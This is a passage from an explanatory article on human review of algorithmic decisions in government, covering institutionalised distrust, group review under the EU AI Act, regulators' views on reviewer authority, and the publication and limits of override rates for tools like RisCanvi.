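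An agency could game the first stage by testing review under unusually good conditions. In the Home Office's asylum trial, for example, caseworkers never saw the summaries that specialists had rejected. A fair test would use ordinary staff with ordinary caseloads and include some wrong outputs. It would also need an agreed definition of a good decision, but Laux points out that one is hard to find when the aim is fairness.

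### Institutionalised distrust and European guidance

Laux proposes "institutionalised distrust", based on the idea that people have better reason to trust institutions that guard against incompetent or self-interested officials. The safeguards would cover both people who take part in a decision and those who check it afterwards, such as auditors. For example, rotating auditors would make them less dependent on repeat business from the companies they inspect, though it would also give them less time to learn how each system works.

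Laux also recommends group decisions in some cases. The EU's AI Act will require two people to confirm some biometric matches, but Laux thinks pooling their judgment would require a third. If three people make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 78% of the time when each person is right 70% of the time, but only 35% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Three officials who see the same recommendation may also make the same mistake, so the agency could pay for three reviewers with little improvement in accuracy.

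European privacy regulators have focused on the reviewer's powers. The Article 29 Working Party wanted review by someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision". An official with 4.5 minutes per case could meet that description and still miss most errors. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the AI Act's duty to address over-reliance falls mainly on the companies that supply AI. However, the agency using the AI controls caseloads, audits and planted tests.

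### Publishing override rates

Allegheny County has published how often its child-welfare staff overrode mandatory flags. In Catalonia, officials disagree with RisCanvi, a program that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, in only 3.2% of cases, according to a report that Agudo and colleagues cite. About 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend, but officials do not see this figure when they decide whether to accept a rating. The figure does not make the other 82% of high-risk ratings wrong, since a high risk is not a certainty.

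Regular publication would let outsiders notice a sudden change. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to record when, why and for whom staff depart from a recommendation. These records could also show whether overrides favour one group.

However, a published override rate can become a target. An official who is expected to override about one case in ten, as Wisconsin's corrections staff are, could do so at random, which would add errors if most of the scores are sound.
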